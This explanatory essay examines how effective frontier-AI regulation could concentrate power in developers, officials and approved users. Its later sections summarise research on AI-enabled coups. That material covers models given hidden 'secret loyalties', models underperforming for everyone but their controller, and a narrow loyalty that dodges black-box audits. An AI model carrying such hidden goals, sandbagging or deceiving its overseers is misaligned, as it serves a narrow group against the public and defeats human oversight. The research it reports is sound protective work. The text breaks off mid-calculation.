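# How those who control access to advanced AI could misuse regulation that works, and the safeguards proposed

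## What is the worry, and how does it differ from regulation that fails?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. These systems can do many kinds of work, so a model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone plan an attack. Governments have therefore begun to write rules that keep most people from using the most dangerous systems. But the company that built a system, the officials who decide on its release, and the customers on an approved list still have access to it. The worry is that these few people will use the systems, or their power over everyone else's access, for their own ends, and that they can do so while the rules work exactly as intended.

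The term "frontier AI" is also used more narrowly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserved it for models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to let a non-expert make a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. Some of them preferred to define frontier AI by its novelty, because a definition based on danger would require a regulator to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules covered it.

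A trained model consists of numbers, called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it (for example, by training away its refusals to help with crime), and copy it as easily as any other file. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A developer can instead keep the weights and let outsiders use the model through a service it controls, which policy writers call structured access. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, often before or instead of releasing it publicly. Anderljung and colleagues observed that a company might never release a model broadly and might use it to develop intellectual property to sell.

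### The tools of regulation

A licensing regime forbids building or releasing certain AI systems without a government permit. The think tank Brookings, in *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" and compares AI licensing with that of sixteenth-century English pubs, when Parliament also made publicans responsible for conduct on their premises. According to an analysis in the online journal Lawfare, a government can require the permit when a developer assembles its hardware, trains the model, or puts it to use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

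Mandatory testing requires developers to check their models for dangerous abilities or to let outsiders check them. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. Some states have adopted related requirements. In *United States*, a survey of the new requirements, the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

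Access restrictions limit who may use a model that already exists. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which has strong cybersecurity skills, to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up a similar group called Daybreak. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that in July 2026 the White House began to dictate which organisations could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

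Chip controls limit the sale of the specialised processors that developers need to train and run large models. The United States uses these controls mainly to restrict what China can buy.

Federal statute in the United States still does not cover much of this. The country had no single comprehensive AI law in the autumn of 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, ordered by President Trump, for government review of models before release, and a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits, signed by six companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework's text by mid-October.

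### The argument in steps

1. The rule succeeds. Terrorists, criminals and careless amateurs cannot get the dangerous systems.
2. The systems still exist, and a small number of people hold them or decide who may use them.
3. Those people can turn the systems, or the rule itself, to their own ends.
4. The rule does not bind them, because its terms concern who gets access and hardly touch what insiders do.
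5. A grave abuse of AI can therefore happen without anyone breaking the rule.

The second step follows from how safety rules treat the most dangerous models. In the scheme sketched by Anderljung and colleagues, a developer sorts each model by its risk. It might release an assistant that can help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. It should not release an assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should instead protect it from theft and consider deleting it. Unless it deletes that model, a developer that complies perfectly still has the most dangerous model in its possession. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments with such a model might need a regulator's approval, which would reduce the developer's control over the model by giving the regulator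 a share of it.

Howard (2023) made the fullest early case for the third step in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay for the research group fast.ai. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. So the public gets a restricted service, while people inside the company can retrain the full model, study its workings and modify its weights. If he is right, every safeguard on the public version widens the gap between what outsiders and insiders can do.

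The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Other laws still apply, so breaking into a rival's computers is a crime whether or not the AI model used is licensed. But a prosecutor has to learn of the crime first, and outsiders see little of internal deployment. Legislators can also write rules that reach insiders. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their work. That would help against a runaway system, but less against a chief executive who is doing the overseeing. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities also doesn't reveal what its owner intends to do with it.

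### Evasion, loss of control and weak rules

Most public debate about AI rules focuses on how they might fail, and the remedies for those failures do little against abuse by insiders.

Regulation can fail because outsiders evade it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts allegations made that year that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped provide restricted chips to China. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. Stricter enforcement and better security are the natural responses to smuggling and theft, but they don't restrain a person who already has lawful access, and good security makes that person's access more exclusive.

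An AI system may also escape everyone's control. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The software caused the problem, apparently without the company intending it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio distinguishes this danger from deliberate misuse in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that even if researchers knew how to control a superhuman system, the world would still lack political institutions to stop a person, a company or a government from abusing it. Better control could even make abuse easier, because someone who wants to misuse a system needs it to follow instructions.

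Rules can also be too weak to matter. The September accord was voluntary, and the president called it "self-policing". The draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), is harder to classify. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, or of causing losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer, and only a federal judge could order the halt. Readers who fear weak rules will see these conditions as loopholes, while those who fear officials with a free hand will see them as safeguards. A reform can thus reduce one danger while adding to the other, and a legislator who treats the two as one problem is likely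 to overlook this.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. A captured regulator can make a rule fail by going easy on everyone. But if it lets established companies help to write the rule and holds newcomers strictly to it, the rule works and the established companies profit. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* treats the lobbying for AI licences as a form of capture, and argues that if the lobbying succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

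### Who has privileged access

People have privileged access to an AI system when they can use it in ways the public cannot, or have authority over it that the public does not. This includes access to unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, and model weights, as well as the power to decide who else gets access.

Company leaders and staff have the most direct access to the systems. Suppose a chief executive who wants to stop a new tax has engineers adjust a chatbot used by millions of people so that its answers slightly favor one candidate over the other. The model would still pass any test for help with weapons. Howard warned of something similar in 2023, writing that whoever secretly controls the model through which people get their information can shape what they believe. The extreme case would be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by using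 AI to do work that once needed many willing people.

Officials who regulate or buy AI may have no access to a model's weights, but they have power over AI companies through permits, contracts and sanctions. A president who dislikes what a chatbot tells its users about him could declare the model unsafe and keep it off the market. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the libertarian Cato Institute argues that little in current US policy would prevent this. It says the executive works under no specific statute or set criteria, need not publish its reasons, and offers the company no appeal. Cato is an advocate that distrusts regulation in general, and its reading of the law reflects that, but this kind of abuse would not require exotic technology or unusual malice.

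Approved users and evaluators form the largest group. A security firm given early access to a model to look for flaws in its clients' software might use it to find a way into a competitor's network. An evaluator might sell what it learns about an unreleased product. Proposals for closer scrutiny would enlarge this group, since every examiner with real access to a model could misuse it.

Control over access can pass from one group to another. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the July change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. Officials replaced company leaders in choosing who gets access, and ordinary users gained no say in the choice.

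### The worry in 2023

Supporters and opponents of regulation both raised the problem in the summer of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and a means of enforcement, and they considered licences for deploying the highest-risk models and perhaps for developing them. They also listed ways their own scheme could go wrong. Licensing could centralise power in the companies that held the licences. A regulator's power over frontier models had "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. And because regulators would depend on private companies for expertise, the rules might favour the industry.

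Their answers were uneven. They offered fairly concrete measures against capture, such as waiting periods before former regulators may work for companies they oversaw. To counter centralisation, they suggested powers to stop abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. Those measures address commercial power and would do little to stop an executive from using an unreleased model to interfere in an election. On abuse by government, they mostly asked where the authority should sit, what checks it needs, and how few powers it could manage with.

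Howard, who gave feedback on the white paper, replied on 10 July that the scheme was fundamentally unsound. He wrote that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and that people who crave power would try to join it or the companies it licensed. He also thought the controls would fail because model weights leak. These two claims are in tension, since a model that everyone has stolen gives nobody an advantage. Howard reconciled them by arguing that leaks would favour the rich and the unscrupulous, who would still be few.

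Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, warned that licensing and limits on open release could harm democracy by concentrating power. If only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls them "may wield dangerously excessive power", which would also threaten markets and stability between states. He argued that vast power tends to corrupt those who hold it, whoever is in charge now, and that a democracy that leads the world in AI today may not stay a democracy. In March 2023, six months before this warning, he had signed the open letter calling for a pause in building more powerful systems, and he still supported strict rules. He proposed that several democracies share the work among a network of independent non-profit laboratories.

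By 2026 people inside the industry were using similar language. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that power in the future could be held by a few companies that control superintelligence or spread among people at large. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) accepted that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but regarded the instinct to centralise access as one of the least examined assumptions in the debate.

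## How does a rule that works put power in fewer hands?

Every tool of AI regulation takes something away from most people and leaves it with a few. The tools differ in what they leave with those few and in how easily those few could abuse it.

### Licences

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need a permit before training any model that will use more than a set amount of computation. To get one, it would submit the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of the model's capabilities, and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator and the developer would together write a list of requirements. The developer could sell the model only after experiments showed that it met them all.

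Officials would therefore learn before the public what every leading developer was building, and could stop it. Developers with permits would benefit too, because much of the cost of an application is the same for a large firm and a small one. If the lawyers, security work and experiments cost $20 million per model, they would add 2% to the price of a $1 billion training run and 20% to that of a $100 million run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the burden to be light, since a computation threshold leaves small developers alone and compliance would be a small fraction of what the large ones spend. But a small firm that wants to match the leaders has to cross the threshold, and must then pay the full cost before its first large model has earned anything.

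If officials can withdraw a licence, its holder also has a reason to please them on matters the licence doesn't cover. Officials have less control over what happens inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the main obstacles to its own scheme. If the regulator refuses to let a developer sell a model, the developer becomes the model's only user.

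### Bans on open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, a critique of the industry from the left, treats this as a danger because no one can patch every copy. It also notes that the operator of a closed service can monitor its users, raise prices or withdraw access. A ban on open release protects these powers because customers lose the option of running a comparable model themselves.

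A government can get the same result without passing a ban. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht recounts that the US administration accepted the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after the company showed how its classifiers (programs that screen requests) made the model refuse dangerous ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove such safeguards through further training. If officials demand these safeguards from everyone, no open-weight model above the danger threshold can pass.

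Open weights spread power less evenly than their supporters suggest, which limits what a ban would take away. Individuals can run small models, but as Truthout points out, adapting and running large ones takes data centres, specialists and private data. A ban would directly hurt mainly the universities, companies and public agencies that can afford to run a large model independently. Ordinary users would lose the benefit of competition from those organisations.

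### Control of chips

Belfield proposes that governments give access to the newest AI chips only to those who join a regulatory scheme. A company that refused oversight could not gather enough chips for a frontier training run. Enforcement would need relatively few people, because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

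Chip controls can restrict developers before there is any model to judge. They remain effective afterwards because developers need advanced chips to serve large numbers of customers. Belfield would apply such controls to whole countries, letting a state import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic rules. He intends this as an incentive to behave safely. But whoever issues the certificate could slow a country's AI industry or deprive it of chips, and that threat would be just as effective at enforcing demands unrelated to safety.

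### The restricted releases of 2026

A developer can also vet users one at a time, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Their programmes are company policy, not law, but they give an idea of how a legal duty to vet users would work.

Anthropic announced in early April that it had given its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations. The launch partners listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page include Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic. An innocent explanation for the choice is that these organisations maintain software that billions of people depend on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. That brought the total to about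 200, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind.

The public got a version on 9 June, less than three months after the first announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But this version, Fable 5, had safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic has continued to offer separate restricted and public versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, as it stood in November, describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. When Fable's safeguards flag a question on either subject, the service usually passes it to an older, weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

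Anthropic runs what amounts to a private licensing office for security teams that want fewer refusals. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, firms that test clients' defences by attacking them must run background checks on staff and show an industry accreditation or similar proof. A small firm without accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These precautions are sensible, but they also make it harder to start such a firm. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, and reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

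OpenAI's restrictions followed a similar course. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers would have its full abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and firms that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check how fairly it chose them. Others can apply to Daybreak, which has a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. OpenAI warns on its help page that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

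| Tier | Who may apply | What approval allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the building of attack tools | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 users; joint review with the US government |
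| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models | GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 models; use of GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the company's models complete requests for advanced cyber work, such as ways around a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to customers approved for the Red tier, completed 95.0% of the requests, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. The test measured willingness more than skill. Sol did better than the specialised model on another OpenAI test, which involved finding and reporting flaws, so approval largely gives customers permission for advanced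 cyber work rather than a more skilled model.

In November the public version fell further behind. In an internal test, GPT-6.2 Astra ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But OpenAI tightened the default limits so far that the stronger model is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

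Employees can use a model before any approved customer does. After GPT-5.6-Cyber finished training, OpenAI's staff used it to search popular software and found over 400 flaws in the core of one operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a machine. OpenAI is working with others to disclose and repair them, but a company that finds such flaws first chooses whom to tell and when. Some models never reach customers. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Outsiders could read the results OpenAI chose to publish but couldn't ask the model their own questions.

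### What a six-month lead is worth

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. If a company keeps each new model to itself for six months, the public is always using the best model of half a year ago. The company's lead is then half a year's progress:

14 to 15 points a year × 0.5 years = 7 to 7.5 points

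That is about the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. Epoch scored o1, from December 2024, at 142.3 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It is as if the company's staff had GPT-5 while everyone else had only o1.

Index points don't translate directly into money or influence, but results on practical tasks suggest how much models can improve in a few months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by mid-November. By the company's own figures, the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, and the score on a difficult programming test rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. A lead of this kind matters most where the first to act wins, as when an attacker finds a software flaw before its maker has repaired it.

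The calculation assumes that no rival releases an equally good model in the meantime. Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities from the general public for under three months, or less than 4 points at Epoch's rate, and in June it expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. A company that waits alone therefore risks losing its lead. If a rule makes every developer wait, none can overtake the others by releasing early. The developers would gain no advantage over one another, but each would stay about 7 points ahead of the public for as long as the rule lasted.

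### Do the leading companies want rules that burden their rivals?

*Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head their companies, among the public supporters of requiring a regulator's approval for frontier AI. In September 2026 both again called for stronger guardrails or a slower pace. The investor Michael Burry dismissed such warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery". Goble discusses that charge in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, without fully endorsing it. She worries that rules may become so expensive to follow that only firms with large legal and compliance departments can comply. Truthout predicts a two-tier arrangement in which AI spreads throughout society while a few companies define its dangers and write the rules.

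Even honest officials could end up with rules that suit the incumbents, because they depend on the companies for expertise. Under *Certified Safe*, today's leading developers would be the first to draw up requirements with the regulator, so their methods could easily become the standard that later firms have to meet.

Goble also gives the counterargument that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist. A maker of fire doors who lobbies for a stricter building code may be right about the danger of fire. The companies' warnings have also brought them setbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and in September it held back a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

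That is only weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI complained that GPT-6.1 did not stay well enough within what users had authorised, which is a product defect as well as a hazard. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company profits from selling the restricted tools too. Because motives are hard to judge, it makes more sense to examine who could afford to comply with the proposed rule, and whether it demands more of more dangerous models or only adds paperwork.

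### Would the frontier be concentrated anyway?

These effects may not matter much, because hardly anyone can afford to build frontier AI anyway. The most expensive training run of 2017 cost about $600,000, according to *Certified Safe*. By 2024 the figure had passed $100 million, and the trend pointed to $1 billion by 2027. Belfield concluded that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise what the next generations of models would need, and that regulating frontier training means regulating a handful of the world's largest companies and their partners. Investment was concentrating without any licensing regime. Goble cites a Federal Trade Commission inquiry that found more than $20 billion of investment in partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers by January 2025.

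The objection is largely right about who can build these systems, since a licence would exclude few firms that had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. But using a finished model is cheap. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both start at $8 for a million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), and anyone with a credit card can buy access to Fable. The price of training therefore doesn't explain why a small hospital's security team has to apply for the abilities that are blocked in Fable.

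Regulation also makes barriers to entry last longer. Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or ways of spreading training over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. Costs would then stop keeping newcomers out, but a licence requirement would still do so until it was repealed. A legal power over access also gives officials a say over the dominant firms, which market concentration alone does not. The Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models under export-control law, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

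The rules in dispute here aim to keep dangerous abilities away from people, so if they succeed, fewer people have those abilities. Regulation does not always concentrate power. Goble points out that antitrust law has also restrained dominant companies, and that a well-drafted statute can preserve competition.

### A lockdown that sustains itself

States have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, from missiles to supercomputers, and Leicht expects them to do the same with AI. He argues that the printing press spread because no government of the time was strong enough to stop it. Modern states have seldom failed to control a powerful technology. When they did, as with strong encryption in the "Crypto Wars", the technology was too elusive to contain. AI depends on enormous data centres, specialised chips, volatile investment and the goodwill of governments, all of which a state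 can use to control it.

Leicht expects the lockdown to grow out of a series of reasonable questions. These include whether anyone could remove the safeguards if a developer publishes the weights, whether someone would get around them if any paying customer may use the model, and whether someone would steal the model if it runs in ordinary data centres. A company can honestly answer that these things are unlikely or would take time. Leicht doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician, and each unsatisfactory answer becomes a reason for another restriction. He sees no malice in the process up to this point, and he takes the security risks seriously.

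His boldest claim is that whoever controls the most advanced AI can then use it to watch for competitors who are catching up, monitor where chips are made and what they are running, and develop better AI faster than anyone else. AI thus helps enforce the restrictions on AI, whereas a printing press gave its owner no way to stop other people from printing.

One part of this mechanism has begun to appear. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, meaning that it can contribute to AI development, and OpenAI also uses it internally. If the best models speed up research, a developer that keeps its strongest system for its own use may pull further ahead, and its advantage would then be larger than the steady 7-point lead in the example above. The idea that AI could police other people's chips and research remains a conjecture.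 Such policing would have to work across borders, against governments with their own chips and spies, and it would have to start early, since Leicht himself expects today's dangerous abilities to reach consumer hardware if nobody intervenes.

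## How could a small group turn advanced AI into political power?

To control an army, a court or a tax office, a group with a lead in AI would still need the people who work there to obey, or would have to replace them. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to replace those workers and then seize a country.

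The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers and labourers. According to the report, such AI is far beyond anything that existed in 2025. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, though many researchers and company leaders consider five to ten years plausible.

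### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his decrees and workers to keep the economy running, and he falls if enough of them refuse. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that East Germany's regime collapsed in 1989 after border guards refused to shoot people trying to escape.

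People who stage coups need helpers. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the rest of the army stood aside. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal as well. A colonel planning a coup in such a country has to tell officers who may report him, and then hope their troops will follow.

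AI could remove both difficulties. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers around the clock, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Robots would add physical labour. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might bring below $1.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Each of those people could quit, strike or talk to a journalist. A leader with enough AI workers would not have to persuade human staff that a project was acceptable.

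### What would make a takeover easier

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that obey only an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

An obedient AI workforce could come about without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's examples, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity, so it follows every legal instruction. Secretly altering the next model to favour the chief executive may not be illegal, in which case the system would help to do it.

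In another example, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't specify what they should do when the two conflict. This is hard to fix because a head of state has legitimate authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis even judges and legislators may disagree about which orders are lawful.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Like a human spy, the system does its official job well enough while working for someone else. Forethought regards the leaders of AI companies as the most likely culprits, since they control how the company builds its models, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also try.

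Rules that work as intended could help give a small group exclusive access to advanced AI. Forethought expects developers to keep the strongest abilities in hacking and military research from the public for safety reasons. Employees may also lose access, while a chief executive could demand unmonitored use citing productivity, and a president could do so citing national security. Once AI can do AI research, the company will no longer need to give its best models to hundreds of human researchers, and only a handful of people might know what the models can do. When Forethought's report appeared, no rule required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

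These conditions reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey every order can have them build a secret loyalty into the next model. If nobody else has equally good AI, others may be unable to detect that loyalty. The model could then underperform for everyone except the chief executive, widening the chief executive's advantage.

### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

In 2025 Forethought believed that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because colleagues would notice the large amount of technical work required and because the deception that researchers could train into models was crude and easy to discover. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AI took over the work. It also expected detection to improve, so it did not claim that an attempt to hide a loyalty would necessarily succeed.

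Later research partly supports this worry. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties, which show only in circumstances set in advance, from broad ones, where the model judges when and how to help. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found, using small samples, that tests from outside rarely exposed a narrow loyalty planted in small models, while checks of the training data did better. The paper also summarises an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to uncover them. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools for examining its internal workings could recover the objective.

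An auditor's chance of detecting a hidden loyalty in a model depends heavily on what the company hands over. An outside auditor with the training data and weights has a reasonable chance of detecting the narrow loyalties that researchers have built so far, but one who can only question the finished model is in a weak position. Nobody has shown how well auditing methods would work against a much more capable model that was trying to pass the audit.

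*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) also mentions a widely used model that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is the closest thing to a secret loyalty seen outside the laboratory. It only counts as one if somebody built in the behaviour deliberately, and training could have produced it by accident, though users would have received slanted answers either way.

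Few people work on the problem. Formation Research, Lamerton's organisation, considers it tractable and neglected, although a group that studies secret loyalties has an interest in saying so.

### How the head of a company might do it

The longest of Forethought's routes begins inside an AI company and ends with the army:

1. The company builds AI that can do AI research, and the chief executive replaces most of the researchers with systems that follow orders.
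2. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor, and outside auditors with weaker AI find nothing.
4. The armed forces buy the company's AI, or use it to design and run their robots.
5. The chief executive gives the order, and the robots obey.

The report illustrates this with the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government project that combines all frontier AI development. Reeves starts to worry that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has the systems made loyal to himself. When the president moves to escalate a conflict abroad, robots surround the White House. Reeves may well believe he is preventing a war. A person with good intentions and great confidence in their own judgement could take the same steps as a would-be dictator.

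This route requires a project so far ahead that nobody else can inspect its work, and an army that depends on that project. If the army bought robots from several suppliers who used different companies' AI, no single developer could subvert enough of them to seize power. That is why the Reeves story starts with a government that has merged its AI companies into one.

A company head could also build a private force. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI research and then its other jobs, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the factories to make small armed drones and uses them against officials and military commanders. Before that order, the company may have done nothing illegal, and regulators would have seen a very successful manufacturer. The drones would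 then appear too quickly for the usual responses to a private army to work.

This second route does not require the state's forces to have automated anything, but it does require an unprecedented economic lead. According to Hadshar, no company today accounts for even 1% of the world's economic output.

### How a head of state might do it

A head of state starts with advantages that no company's chief executive has, such as command of the armed forces and the power to declare an emergency. Patel describes AI as giving everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already hold, and a government holds a monopoly on violence. The most direct route is an army of robots that puts the leader's orders first. A president who controlled it could order the arrest of the legislature without asking any soldiers to take part.

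In a variant of this scenario, the robots obey the proper chain of command, but only the president and a few officials can use the government's best hacking AI. When legislators oppose the president, he uses it to disable some of the army's robots and take over the rest. Forethought thinks this could work if most of the robots shared the same flaws, which is more likely if one company's AI designed them all.

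An elected leader might be able to seize power without robots. Forethought describes an "executive coup" that starts with steps familiar from ordinary politics. The leader places frontier AI under a new agency, citing national security, and gets private use of a vast AI workforce skilled in law, strategy and persuasion. The governing party uses precisely targeted messages to win election after election. AI then helps monitor the population and find grounds for prosecuting opponents. Finally, the leader stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature.

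Much of this could happen under existing laws, because governments often have powers they lack the staff to use. Suppose a tax office has enough staff to audit only one return in a hundred. With cheap AI, it could audit every donor to the opposition and would find genuine mistakes in many of their returns. Each penalty would be lawful, and a court reviewing them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

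Replacing officials also removes people who might refuse an order or report it. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

Officers could also stage a coup themselves by deceiving their colleagues. In another of the report's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. A few officers with advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that a coup has already succeeded with broad support. Coups often depend on looking inevitable, so the false claim could persuade enough of the army to go along for the coup to succeed.

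### The falling cost of watching everyone

Surveillance is the closest of these routes to being used in practice. Cameras and phones have long recorded more than any police force could study. AI systems can also interpret this data, as a writer in The Argument points out. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. An officer could ask who visited a certain building last week without assigning anyone to watch the recordings.

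The Chinese state already combines camera footage with other data about people, according to a May 2026 report by the German broadcaster DW, which the US think tank R Street quotes in *Forget the Singularity*. R Street adds that the authorities can predict people's movements, though outsiders would find this hard to check.

Patel estimated in March 2026 what it would cost to have AI look at the footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one image from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per image, at a price of $0.10 per million tokens of input. The calculation runs as follows:

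86,400 seconds a day ÷ 10 = 8,640 images per camera a day

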